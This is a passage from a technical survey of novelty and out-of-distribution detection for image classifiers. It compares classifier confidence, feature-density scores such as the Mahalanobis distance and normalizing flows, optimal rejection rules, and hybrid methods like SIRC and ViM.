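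### Density is not the probability of being novel

Li and colleagues object to the score itself, not just to the models that compute it. The probability that an input is novel depends, as in Smyth's formula, on the density ratio p(x | novel) / p(x), and a model of the training data provides only the denominator.

Unlike the density, the ratio does not depend on the choice of coordinates. In the snout example, lengths of 0.5 and 2 have the same density, and so count as equally novel, if a biologist records the logarithm of length. If the biologist records length itself, which is just as valid, the longer snout has only a quarter of the density of the shorter one. Switching from log length to length multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio by 1/x, so the factor cancels. A threshold on p(x) alone amounts to Smyth's assumption that unknown inputs have a flat density, and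 that assumption depends on the coordinates because a density that is flat in length is not flat in log length.

The objection also applies to typicality, because someone has to choose which property the test measures. For example, a point at the origin of a high-dimensional normal distribution looks very atypical if the test measures its distance from the origin, but perfectly typical if the test uses the average of the coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly every draw.

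The score also depends on how finely the model distinguishes categories. For example, the training data might be half cats and half dogs, with ten equally common cat breeds and a thousand equally common dog breeds. A model that learns the frequency of every breed assigns each dog breed one hundredth the probability of each cat breed. These probabilities are accurate, but they make ordinary dogs look novel, which is a problem if the goal is only to detect other animals.

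Li and colleagues use two normal distributions to show that a model that fits the training data better can be worse at detecting novel data. The training data have mean 0, the novel data have mean 2 and both have variance 1. A model with the correct mean of 0 treats an input as more novel the further it lies from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the model's mean far to the left ruins the fit but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because larger inputs then get higher novelty scores. This model detects better only because the novel data lie to the right of the training data. If the novel data had mean −2 instead, its AUROC would be 0.08. The example therefore does not show how to choose a model without knowing the novel data.

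The same separation appeared in their experiments with images. They trained flows of different sizes on CelebA and used each to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the poorest fit also detected poorly, but beyond a certain point a better fit went with a lower AUROC. They also tested a diffusion transformer, a much stronger image generator, trained on ImageNet. Its diffusion loss detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. When they added noise to texture images, the model often restored them accurately although it had never trained on them. The ability to restore images so far outside the training data helps with generation, but it makes novel images harder to detect.

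### The density of a classifier's features

If raw pixels contain too much irrelevant detail, a density model can use a classifier's features. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted flows to the features of a network trained on ImageNet. The AUROC was close to 1 when the flows were trained on CelebA or SVHN. When they were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, it was 0.73, compared with less than 0.1 for flows trained on pixels. The features have 1,792 dimensions, more than half as many as the pixel input, so lower dimension alone cannot explain the improvement.

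The best-known feature density is much simpler than a flow. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit one Gaussian to the features of each class. Each class c has its own mean μ_c, and all classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features vary around their class means and how they vary together. For an input with features h, the Mahalanobis score is

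M(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

This score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Apart from a constant, it is twice the negative log density under that class's Gaussian.

The choice of Gaussians comes from the form of the classifier. The log density of h under class c is

μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ h − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c − ½ hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant.

The first two terms are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the form of a logit. The third is the same for every class, so it cancels in softmax. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore imply a softmax classifier, but the converse does not follow. Lee and colleagues say only that a trained classifier's features might be Gaussian. In support, they found that choosing the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the softmax classifier.

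The Mahalanobis score depends on the third term, but classifier confidence does not. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier has two uncorrelated features, each with a spread of 1. The first is snout length, which averages 1 for cats and 3 for dogs, and the second averages 0 for both.

| Input | Features | Confidence | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | (3, 0) | 0.88 | 0 |
| Animal between cat and dog | (2, 0) | 0.50 | 1 |
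| Aeroplane | (3, 5) | 0.88 | 25 |
| Animal with a huge snout | (10, 0) | above 0.999999 | 49 |

The classifier is equally confident about the aeroplane and the dog because the second feature does not help separate cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis score does distinguish them. It is also low for the in-between animal, which is ambiguous but not unusual, and high for the input with the huge snout, which the classifier labels with near certainty.

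In separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN, this plain score reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for MSP. Lee and colleagues' often-quoted figure of 0.991 comes from adding two steps to the method. One alters each test image slightly to move it closer to its nearest class before scoring. The other computes the score at several layers of the network and takes a weighted sum, with weights learned from validation samples.

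The improvement does not occur in every setting. Li and colleagues fitted the same Gaussians to a ResNet-50's features on ImageNet, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features are spread. As they did, the fit to the training data steadily worsened and the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD steadily rose. One plausible reason is that Σ⁻¹ magnifies small deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary, whether or not new classes differ from the training classes in those directions.

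### Flows on frozen features

A flow can replace the Gaussians if the features have a more complicated distribution. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, trained Glow on the features of trained classifiers with frozen weights. The flow uses no class labels. The table compares its AUROC with that of MSP for two classifiers, with ImageNet as the training data. SUN and Places are scene datasets.

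| Classifier and score | Textures | iNaturalist | SUN | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MSP | 0.805 | 0.884 | 0.816 | 0.805 |
| ResNet-50, flow | 0.982 | 0.818 | 0.786 | 0.725 |
| Swin-T, MSP | 0.817 | 0.899 | 0.813 | 0.803 |
| Swin-T, flow | 0.929 | 0.922 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

The flow does far better than classifier confidence on textures but, with ResNet-50, worse on everything else. The pattern is similar for CIFAR-10, where the flow scored 0.961 on SVHN against 0.886 for MSP, but both scored 0.859 on CIFAR-100. Feature density therefore works best when the novel images look least like the training data.

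These results depend on rescaling every feature vector to length 1. Without this step, the ResNet-50 flow's AUROC on iNaturalist fell from 0.818 to 0.498, no better than guessing. Cook and colleagues explain that an unusually clear picture of a cat can produce an unusually long feature vector, to which a flow would assign a low likelihood.

They also trained each flow for only one pass through the data. In one run, the AUROC fell from 0.961 after the first pass to 0.844 after a thousand, and the decline began long before the loss on held-out training-type data started to rise. ResFlow, which they regard as the better density estimator, had a lower AUROC than Glow on CIFAR-100, at 0.803 against 0.859. Like the Gaussian experiment of Li and colleagues, these results show that a model can fit the data better yet detect novelty worse. In practice, it is hard to know when to stop training, because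 the best time depends on the novel data and can't be determined from the training data alone.

### How separate feature density is from confidence

Confidence and feature density both depend on features that the classifier learned for its task. In the table of cats and dogs, the Mahalanobis score detected the aeroplane only because the network happened to keep a second feature that it did not need. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537.

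Li and colleagues measured how much information the features lack by training a linear classifier to separate ImageNet images from novel ones. A real detector couldn't do this because it wouldn't have the novel images in advance. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below a perfect score. They call this shortfall irreducible, but it limits only linear separation of the last-layer features. Irrelevant features also made the Mahalanobis score less accurate. Keeping only the feature directions most useful for a given novel collection raised the score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist worse.

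Earlier layers retain more of the original image, and Lee and colleagues found that their scores often detected novel images better at those layers than at the last one. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar loss in a flow trained on ImageNet. As the training objective shifted from modelling images to classifying them, the flow's average AUROC for detecting blurred, noisy and other corrupted images fell from 0.775 to 0.442. Corruption is a covariate shift, however, so the loss may not matter to an operator who wants to accept a blurry image of a dog.

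Cook and colleagues found that rescaling the features made the flow's density behave more like confidence. The density had no correlation with feature length or with whether the classifier was right until the features were rescaled, after which it correlated with both. Rescaling might be expected to make the two signals more independent, because the length of a feature vector is closely tied to confidence. It was also the change that most improved feature density as a detector, but it leaves less for a hybrid to gain by adding the two signals.

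## When an ideal detector needs both signals

Confidence and feature density overlap, and whether an ideal detector needs both depends on the task. A detector that only has to recognise novel inputs needs only the density ratio, p(x | novel) / p(x). A detector that must also avoid wrong labels, and so reject the blurred cat as well as the aeroplane, needs both the ratio and the confidence, even if it knows both exactly. Papers call this combined task selective classification with out-of-distribution detection, or SCOD.

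### The optimal rejection rule

Narasimhan and colleagues derive the best rule for the combined task from the costs of three mistakes.

- Rejecting an in-distribution input costs c_in.
- Accepting a novel input costs c_out.
- Accepting an in-distribution input but giving it the wrong label costs 1 − c_in − c_out.

The costs add up to 1 because only their relative sizes matter. The detector should minimise the total expected cost,

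c_in P(reject | in-distribution) + c_out P(accept | novel) + (1 − c_in − c_out) P(accept and mislabel | in-distribution).

This total is a sum over all possible inputs, so the detector can minimise it by making the cheaper choice for each input separately. Let m(x) be the true probability of the most probable class for input x. Rejecting x adds c_in p(x) to the total. Accepting x and giving it the most probable label adds

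(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − m(x)) p(x) + c_out p(x | novel).

The detector should reject x when accepting costs more. Dividing both amounts by p(x) gives the optimal rule, which is to reject when

(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − m(x)) + c_out p(x | novel) / p(x) > c_in.

If p(x) is zero, the input cannot be in-distribution and the detector always rejects it.

Suppose c_in = 0.2 and c_out = 0.3, which leaves a cost of 0.5 for a wrong label. The table applies the rule to four photographs given to the cat-and-dog classifier.

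| Photograph | Confidence | Density ratio | 0.5 × (1 − confidence) | 0.3 × ratio | Sum | Decision (limit 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cat | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.035 | accept |
| Blurred cat | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.03 | 0.255 | reject |
| Wolf | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.305 | reject |
| Dog at dusk | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.12 | 0.220 | reject |

The rule rejects the blurred cat because its label is uncertain, and the wolf because it is as probable among novel inputs as among cats and dogs. Neither term exceeds 0.2 for the dog at dusk, but their sum does.

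The rule is equivalent to rejecting an input when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold that rises with the density ratio. With these costs, the threshold is 0.6 + 0.6 × ratio, which gives 0.66 for the two cats and 0.84 for the dog at dusk. When the ratio exceeds two thirds, the threshold is above 1, so the detector rejects the input at any confidence.

A detector with one fixed threshold for each signal cannot reproduce this rule. To reject the dog at dusk, it would need a confidence threshold above 0.80 or a ratio threshold below 0.4. The stricter confidence threshold would also reject a photograph with confidence 0.80 and ratio 0, although the loss from accepting that photograph is only 0.10. The stricter ratio threshold would also reject a photograph with confidence 0.99 and ratio 0.4, for which the loss from accepting is only 0.125.

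### How common novel inputs are

The rule does not mention how often novel inputs occur, so an operator has to allow for this when choosing the costs. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive an equivalent rule that includes the share π of novel inputs. If a wrong label costs 1, the density ratio gets the weight

(cost of accepting a novel input − cost of rejecting it) × π / (1 − π).

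If we divide the example's costs by 0.5, so that a wrong label costs 1, the ratio gets a weight of 0.6. If half of all inputs are novel, this weight means that accepting a novel input costs 0.6 times as much as a wrong label. If only one in ten is novel, it means accepting one costs 5.4 times as much. The same rule therefore suits both an operator who meets many fairly harmless novel inputs and one who meets a few dangerous ones.

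Many operators would find it easier to set limits than costs. For example, they might require the detector to accept at least 80% of in-distribution inputs and at most 10% of novel ones. Franc and colleagues prove that the best rule still adds a multiple of the density ratio to the chance of a wrong label. The later paper *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) gives the multiple explicitly for a related problem, in which the operator sets only the minimum share t of in-distribution inputs to accept. The detector then minimises (1 − α) times the error rate on accepted in-distribution inputs plus α times the share of novel inputs accepted. The multiple is αt / (1 − α), however common novel inputs are. When α = 0.5 and t = 0.9, it is 0.9.

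This result also holds for an imperfect classifier if 1 − m(x) is replaced by the true chance that the classifier's chosen label is wrong. A network's softmax confidence gives only an estimate of that chance.

### Confidence alone and density ratio alone

If accepting novel inputs costs nothing, c_out is 0 and the optimal rule reduces to

1 − m(x) > c_in / (1 − c_in).

This is Chow's rule, which uses confidence alone. With c_in = 0.2, the detector rejects inputs whose confidence is below 0.75. *Soft Dice Confidence* (Borges, Pacheco and Silva, 2024) traces the rule to Chow's work between 1957 and 1970 and notes that replacing the true class probabilities with a network's softmax estimates gives MSP. MSP therefore began as an estimate of the best score for avoiding wrong labels, and researchers later used it for novelty detection.

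If wrong labels cost nothing, c_in + c_out = 1 and the confidence term disappears. The detector rejects an input when

p(x | novel) / p(x) > c_in / (1 − c_in).

With c_in = 0.2, it rejects every input whose ratio exceeds 0.25. This is pure novelty detection, the task that AUROC and FPR95 measure.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that, among all rules that wrongly reject a given share of in-distribution inputs, a threshold on the density ratio catches the largest share of novel inputs. Any increasing function of the ratio, such as its logarithm, does equally well because it ranks inputs in the same order. The lemma assumes that both densities are completely specified. *Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification* (2024) explains the lemma plainly.

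*Know When to Abstain* (2025) applies the same lemma to selective classification, where the two groups are the inputs the classifier labels correctly and those it labels wrongly. The density of x is proportional to m(x) p(x) in the correct group and to (1 − m(x)) p(x) in the wrong group. Because p(x) cancels, their ratio is proportional to m(x) / (1 − m(x)), which depends only on confidence. Density therefore adds nothing to perfect confidence in pure selective classification, while pure novelty detection needs only a perfect density ratio.

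### Why a hybrid can still improve novelty detection

Franc, Prusa and Paplham illustrate the difference between the tasks with a simulation that uses one-dimensional inputs and known densities. The three known classes follow normal distributions with means −1, 1 and 3 and variance 1, while novel inputs cluster around 3 with variance 0.2. The novel inputs therefore lie in the middle of a known class, where confidence is high. The error rates in the table are for detectors that accept at least 70% of in-distribution inputs and at most 20% of novel ones.

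| Score | AUROC | Error rate on accepted in-distribution inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong label alone | 0.76 | cannot meet the limits |
| Density ratio alone | 0.88 | 15.7% |
| Sum, with weight 0.2 on the ratio | 0.86 | 14.3% |
| Sum, with the best weight for each pair of limits | 0.88 | 13.3% |

Adding confidence reduces the error rate but does not raise AUROC above 0.88. With a fixed weight of 0.2 on the ratio, it lowers AUROC slightly. A benchmark that reports only AUROC would therefore show no benefit from confidence here, although confidence helps an operator who also wants correct labels.

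A hybrid can beat a density score at pure novelty detection only if the density score is an imperfect estimate of the density ratio. The same is true when the density is over a classifier's last-layer features. The true density ratio of those features gives the best detection possible from them, and the classifier computes its confidence from the same features, so adding confidence cannot improve detection.

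A generative model estimates only the denominator of the density ratio, often poorly. Classifier confidence can partly make up for the missing numerator, the density among novel inputs, but whether it helps depends on where those inputs lie. Suppose two photographs have the same density among cats and dogs, but one shows an animal halfway between a cat and a dog. If most novel inputs are foxes that combine features of both, the in-between animal has the higher density ratio, and the classifier's low confidence correctly marks it as more novel. If most are wolves that look like unusually clear examples of dogs, treating low confidence as a sign of novelty makes detection worse.

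### When confidence points the wrong way

Narasimhan and colleagues analyse the second possibility in an open-set problem where one class is missing from training. Let the missing class be foxes. Because the classifier's probabilities cover only cats and dogs, its confidence is

P(best known class | x) / (1 − P(fox | x)).

Besides ignoring the chance of an unknown class, confidence can rank two photographs in the wrong order, as in these invented cases.

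| Photograph | P(cat) | P(dog) | P(fox) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If half of all test photographs show foxes and c_in and c_out are both 0.5, the best detector rejects photographs that are more likely than not to show a fox. It accepts A and rejects B. No confidence threshold can do this, because any threshold that rejects B also rejects A.

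Narasimhan and colleagues write the best rule as one that rejects an input when its confidence is above a threshold, the reverse of normal practice. The threshold differs between inputs. For A it is 0.60 / 0.5 = 1.2, which no confidence can reach, and for B it is 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18. The result does not mean that high confidence is generally a sign of novelty.

They also simulated four classes, each following a spherical normal distribution, and withheld one from training. Both confidence and the maximum logit were noticeably higher on the withheld class than on the known ones. More generally, they prove that any fixed confidence threshold gives the wrong decision on every input for some class probabilities.

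### Estimating the rule in practice

To use the optimal rule, a detector has to replace the true confidence and density ratio with estimates. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimator. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that a detector with accurate estimates performs nearly as well as the ideal one. Its loss exceeds the ideal detector's by at most a constant times the average errors in the estimated class probabilities and in a rescaled version of the ratio.

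Their black-box estimator needs only in-distribution data. It uses MSP for the confidence and replaces the true density ratio with the reciprocal of an existing score that is meant to be high for familiar inputs. They tried two such scores. The L1 score is the sum of the absolute values of the features, and the residual score is based on how far the features stray from the directions in which the training features mainly vary.

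Each test used equal numbers of in-distribution and novel images. Accepting an image carried a penalty of 0.25 if its label was wrong and 0.75 if it was novel, and these penalties were averaged over all accepted images at each rejection rate. The table shows the area under the curve of average penalty against rejection rate, so lower values are better. Each pair lists the in-distribution data set first.

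| Score | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / Textures | ImageNet / iNaturalist | ImageNet / Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.318 | 0.350 | 0.195 | 0.220 |
| Maximum logit | 0.284 | 0.332 | 0.195 | 0.223 |
| Energy | 0.285 | 0.328 | 0.199 | 0.227 |
| MSP with L1 score | 0.223 | 0.241 | 0.219 | 0.270 |
| MSP with residual score | 0.204 | 0.461 | 0.162 | 0.252 |

On CIFAR-100, the combination with the L1 score beat all three single scores on each of the five novel collections in the main test. On ImageNet, it did worse than MSP alone on all eight novel collections. The residual combination beat MSP on five of those eight, but did much worse on CIFAR-100 against Textures. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is only as good as its estimate of the density ratio. They do not report results for the L1 and residual scores alone, so some of the improvement over MSP may come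 from a better novelty score rather than from combining two signals.

Their loss-based estimator also uses unlabelled images that the system has collected in operation, some of them novel. A network learns to tell this mixture from the training data, which yields an estimate of p(x | mixture) / p(x). If a share q of the mixture is in-distribution, then

p(x | novel) / p(x) = (p(x | mixture) / p(x) − q) / (1 − q).

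For example, if q = 0.9 and a photograph is 1.4 times as probable in the mixture as in the training data, its density ratio is (1.4 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 5. Dividing by 0.1 also multiplies errors by ten, so mistaking 1.4 for 1.5 changes the result from 5 to 6. The estimate of q comes from images known to be in-distribution, for which the ratio of mixture to training density should equal q.

With CIFAR-100 as the training data, this estimator had the lowest cost on five of seven novel collections when the mixture contained images from the collection used in the test. When the mixture contained images from a different collection, one of the black-box estimators did better on four of five. According to Narasimhan and colleagues, this is probably because the network had learned the density ratio for the wrong kind of novel image.

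### A comparison with each signal alone

The experiments in *SCOD* separate the effect of combining the signals from the quality of the novelty score. Franc, Paplham and Prusa trained the detector on examples of the novel images, from which it learned a close approximation to the density ratio, and tested it on other images from the same collections. They compared confidence alone, the estimated ratio alone and the weighted sum that their theory prescribes. The table shows the combined error as a percentage, averaged over acceptance rates. This measure gives equal weight to the error rate on accepted ImageNet photographs and the share of novel images accepted. SSB-Hard contains ImageNet-like photographs from 980 other classes.

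| Score | SSB-Hard | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (MSP) | 17.47 | 9.35 | 12.15 |
| Estimated density ratio | 14.14 | 11.22 | 11.75 |
| Weighted sum | 6.10 | 4.35 | 4.48 |

On all five novel collections, the summed score had a loss between 33% and 62% lower than the better of its two parts. This supports the theory for the combined task. It does not show that confidence improves novelty detection, because the loss also includes misclassifications, which the density ratio does not measure. Franc and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could not normally obtain such a good ratio.

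The prescribed weight also assumes that the novelty score is in the units of a density ratio. When Franc and colleagues used this weight to add the residual score to confidence on ImageNet against iNaturalist, the cost rose from about 9 for confidence alone to 18.5. Choosing the weight on the test data lowered the cost to 9.0, slightly better than confidence alone, but an operator who has not seen the novel data could not choose the weight this way.

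Learning the ratio from an unlabelled mixture is more practical. On SSB-Hard, the cost was 6.4 when half the mixture was novel, almost as low as with labelled novel examples. When only a tenth was novel, the cost was 17.2, barely below the 17.4 for confidence alone.

### The premises of the case for hybrids

The usual argument for using a hybrid in pure novelty detection rests on three premises:

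- Confidence and the generative score each miss some novel inputs.
- They miss different ones.
- A rule chosen without seeing novel data can exploit the difference.

Theory shows that classifier confidence and even a perfect density model can miss novel inputs. Experiments with house numbers, textures and ImageNet-OOD show that this happens often with real data.

Theory also shows that the two signals can miss different novel inputs. In the earlier example with two features, the Mahalanobis score flagged an aeroplane that the classifier confidently called a dog. Theory cannot show how much the misses differ in practice, because that depends on the network and on the novel inputs. Suppose each signal's threshold wrongly flags 5% of in-distribution inputs, and that confidence misses 40 of 100 novel inputs while the density score misses 30. If the misses are independent, only about 12 novel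 inputs escape both. If confidence misses everything that the density score misses, 30 escape both, and adding confidence catches no additional novel inputs.

Combining the two signals may not improve detection even if they miss different novel inputs, because they also raise different false alarms. In this example, each signal alone wrongly flags 5% of in-distribution inputs, so a detector that flags an input whenever either signal does could wrongly flag up to 10%. To return to 5%, the operator has to set a stricter threshold for flagging on at least one signal, and the detector then misses more novel inputs. A fair test compares the hybrid with each component at the same false-alarm rate, or compares their AUROC, which averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates.

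Theoretical results are mostly negative on whether a rule chosen in advance can exploit the difference. Franc, Paplham and Prusa prove that no method that learns only from in-distribution data is guaranteed to come close to the best detector for every possible novel source, however much data it has. Their proof covers the combined task and builds on a similar result for novelty detection alone. For example, photographs of cats and dogs don't show whether the novel inputs will be foxes or aeroplanes, so a method trained on them has to choose the same rule in either case, even though the best rule may differ.

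A hybrid can still work well on the novel inputs that occur in practice if its designers have made a correct assumption about them. Designers who add confidence to density, for example, assume that novel inputs tend to have lower confidence than in-distribution inputs of the same density. Only experiments can test such an assumption, and the designers must fix the weight between the two signals before they see the novel data. If they tune it on the test collection, the experiment shows that a good combination exists but not that an operator could have found it without that data.

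## Combining two finished scores

The simplest hybrids combine the scores of a classifier and a density model without changing either model. The designer has to choose a formula, put the two scores on a common scale and choose how to weight them, usually without any novel inputs to learn from.

### How much a sum can gain

Suppose two scores each follow a normal distribution with variance 1, both on in-distribution inputs and on novel ones. Novel inputs average d_1 higher on the first score and d_2 higher on the second. A single score then has an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. If the scores have correlation ρ within each group of inputs, the weighted sum w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 has an AUROC of

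Φ((w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2) / √(2(w_1² + w_2² + 2ρ w_1 w_2))).

The table gives the result for equal weights.

| First score | Second score | Correlation | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1.5, AUROC 0.856 | d = 1.5, AUROC 0.856 | 0 | 0.933 |
| d = 1.5, AUROC 0.856 | d = 1.5, AUROC 0.856 | 0.8 | 0.868 |
| d = 2.0, AUROC 0.921 | d = 0.5, AUROC 0.638 | 0 | 0.894 |

Adding two equally good, independent scores doubles the gap between novel and in-distribution inputs but increases the spread only by a factor of √2, because random variations partly cancel. At a correlation of 0.8, the scores share most of their variation, and the gain shrinks to about one point. This matters for hybrids because classifier confidence and feature density come from the same features.

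In the last row, the sum performs worse than the stronger score alone. The weaker score adds as much random variation as the stronger one but only a quarter of the separation. If the scores are independent, an equal-weight sum beats the stronger score only when the weaker score has more than 0.41 times the stronger score's separation. For a stronger score with an AUROC of 0.921, the weaker one would therefore need an AUROC above 0.72. Weighting the scores in proportion to d, here 4 to 1, would raise the sum's AUROC to 0.928, but an operator needs novel inputs to measure d.

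### Normalised sums

Confidence never exceeds 1, while a Mahalanobis score can run into the hundreds, so adding the raw numbers would leave confidence with almost no influence. A normalised sum first subtracts each score's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

(s_1 − μ_1)/σ_1 + (s_2 − μ_2)/σ_2.

The constants come from in-distribution inputs alone, preferably ones held out from training, because a classifier tends to be more confident on its training images.

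The earlier cat-and-dog classifier uses two features. If the features of each class follow a normal distribution, confidence over many cats and dogs averages about 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the Mahalanobis score averages 1.7 with a standard deviation of 1.8.

| Input | Confidence | Mahalanobis score | Standardised −confidence | Standardised Mahalanobis | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
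| Typical dog | 0.88 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.94 | −1.19 |
| Animal between cat and dog | 0.50 | 1 | 2.13 | −0.39 | 1.74 |
| Aeroplane | 0.88 | 25 | −0.25 | 12.94 | 12.69 |
| Animal with a huge snout | above 0.999999 | 49 | −1.00 | 26.28 | 25.28 |

The sum ranks all three odd inputs above the typical dog. Standardising gives the two scores the same typical spread but not the same extremes. Confidence can add at most 2.13 here, while the Mahalanobis score has no upper limit. The Mahalanobis score therefore determines the ranking in clear cases, and confidence does so among inputs with ordinary features.

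Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, averaged 14 standardised scores for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The average had a mean AUROC of 0.893 over eight datasets of novel images, compared with 0.884 for the best single score. Rescaling each score by its minimum and maximum instead of standardising it gave 0.891. These results are weak evidence about pairing one confidence score with one density score, because several of the 14 already mix features and logits. Li and colleagues found that Hybrid-Add, the two-score sum described earlier, improved results for some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

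### Products and the problem of scale

The product of density and confidence, p(x) · max p_k, needs no constants and is the joint density of the input and its most probable label. Its weakness is easier to see in its logarithm, log p(x) + log max p_k.

With ten classes, confidence lies between 0.1 and 1, so its logarithm spans at most 2.3 nats (units of the natural logarithm). Log densities vary far more. If a flow maps images to 3,072 independent standard normal coordinates and stretches space equally everywhere, the log density has a standard deviation of about 39 nats over in-distribution images. Adding log confidence can then reverse the order of two images only if their log densities differ by less than 2.3 nats, which happens in about 3% of pairs.

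For the other 97%, the result depends on density alone, even when the density is wrong. The flow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers a log density about 2,300 nats too high on average, a thousand times more than confidence could correct. Raising the density to a small power λ would balance the two scores, but the logarithm of the product would then be a weighted sum, with λ as a weight that someone has to choose.

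Multiplying two scores can also fail when neither is a density. The detector GradNorm multiplies a softmax-based score by the L1 score of the features. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) tested it on ResNet-50 classifiers trained on 200 ImageNet classes. GradNorm separated novel images from correctly classified known ones with an average AUROC of 0.852 across nine novel collections, above the L1 score alone (0.782) but well below the maximum softmax probability (MSP, 0.910). It was also much worse than MSP at separating correct from incorrect predictions on known classes (0.602 against 0.904).

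Xia and Bouganis point out that adding a constant to one factor changes how a product behaves. If two inputs have feature scores of 1 and 2, the higher score doubles the product, but after 100 is added to both scores, it raises the product by only about 1%. A sum has the opposite sensitivity, since its ranking of inputs can change when one score's units change but not when a constant is added.

An overconfident classifier can dominate a product of probabilities too. In *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles*, Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran (2026) used an electronic nose, an array of gas sensors, to identify root diseases from the air around infected acorns. They withheld each of five pathogens in turn and tested whether the system flagged its smell as new. A neural network's confidence had an average AUROC of 0.567, while a support vector machine's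 had 0.958. Averaging the two classifiers' probabilities gave 0.952, but multiplying them class by class and rescaling the products to sum to 1 gave only 0.763.

Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 to two diseases and the support vector machine assigns 0.5 to each. Averaging them gives a top probability of about 0.75, which still reflects the support vector machine's uncertainty. Multiplying them and rescaling gives 0.999, the same as the network alone.

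### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis designed Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC) for the combined task of avoiding both novel inputs and wrong labels. It starts from a confidence score and lets a feature score intervene only when the features look unusual. With MSP as the confidence score, and with the sign reversed so that higher means more novel, the formula is

(1 − MSP) · (1 + exp(−b(S − a))),

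where S is a feature score that is high for familiar inputs. They set a three standard deviations below the in-distribution mean of S and b to one divided by that standard deviation, so SIRC needs only in-distribution data. If u counts how many standard deviations an input's feature score lies on the unfamiliar side of the mean, the second factor is simply 1 + exp(u − 3).

| Photograph | 1 − MSP | u | 1 + exp(u − 3) | SIRC |
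|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cat | 0.01 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.011 |
| Blurred cat | 0.45 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.47 |
| Aeroplane | 0.05 | 6 | 21.1 | 1.05 |
| Striped fabric | 0.0001 | 6 | 21.1 | 0.002 |

For inputs with ordinary features, the factor is close to 1, so SIRC ranks them by confidence and keeps its ability to find wrong labels. The aeroplane's unusual features raise its score above the blurred cat's. The formula fails on the striped fabric. Its features are just as unusual, but the classifier's confidence that it shows a tabby cat is so high that the product stays below the score of a real, sharp cat.

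The best reported version of SIRC combined softmax entropy with the residual score. Its average AUROC on the nine novel collections was 0.934, against 0.918 for entropy and 0.585 for the residual alone. At a threshold that accepted 95% of correctly classified known images, it accepted 30% of novel images, against 38% for entropy. More than half of the gain in average AUROC over entropy came from one collection of randomly generated noise, where AUROC rose from 0.905 to 0.990. SIRC did no better than entropy on iNaturalist species images or on classes closely related to the known ones.

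SIRC performs almost as well as the confidence score alone when the feature score is useless. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual alone had an AUROC of 0.381, worse than guessing, but adding it to entropy through SIRC lowered the AUROC only from 0.969 to 0.967. A misleading feature score does no harm as long as its values for novel inputs look like those for familiar ones, because the second factor then stays near 1.

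Narasimhan and colleagues object that the optimal rule for the combined task adds the confidence and density terms, whereas SIRC multiplies them, so SIRC may be sub-optimal in general. Their experiments combine MSP with the same feature scores under both rules. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and L1 as the feature score, their additive rule had a lower cost than SIRC on all five datasets of novel inputs in the main test, for example 0.223 against 0.295 on SVHN.

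On ImageNet, the multiplicative rule, SIRC, was safer than the additive rule. With the L1 score, the additive rule was up to 0.096 worse than MSP alone, while SIRC was never more than 0.007 worse. With the residual score, SIRC beat MSP on seven of eight collections and was 0.002 worse on the eighth. The additive rule is better if its density term approximates the true ratio, but SIRC degrades results less if the feature score is a poor substitute for that ratio.

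### ViM

Virtual-logit Matching (ViM) turns the residual into an extra logit for an imaginary "novel" class. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed it because logits omit any part of the features that the output layer ignores, while the residual does not reflect which known class an input resembles.

The method has three steps:

1. Find the principal subspace, the main directions of variation of the training features, and measure the length r of the part of an input's feature vector that lies outside it.
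2. Multiply r by a constant α to obtain the virtual logit. The constant is the average largest logit over training images divided by their average residual, so that the virtual logit is on average as large as the largest real one.
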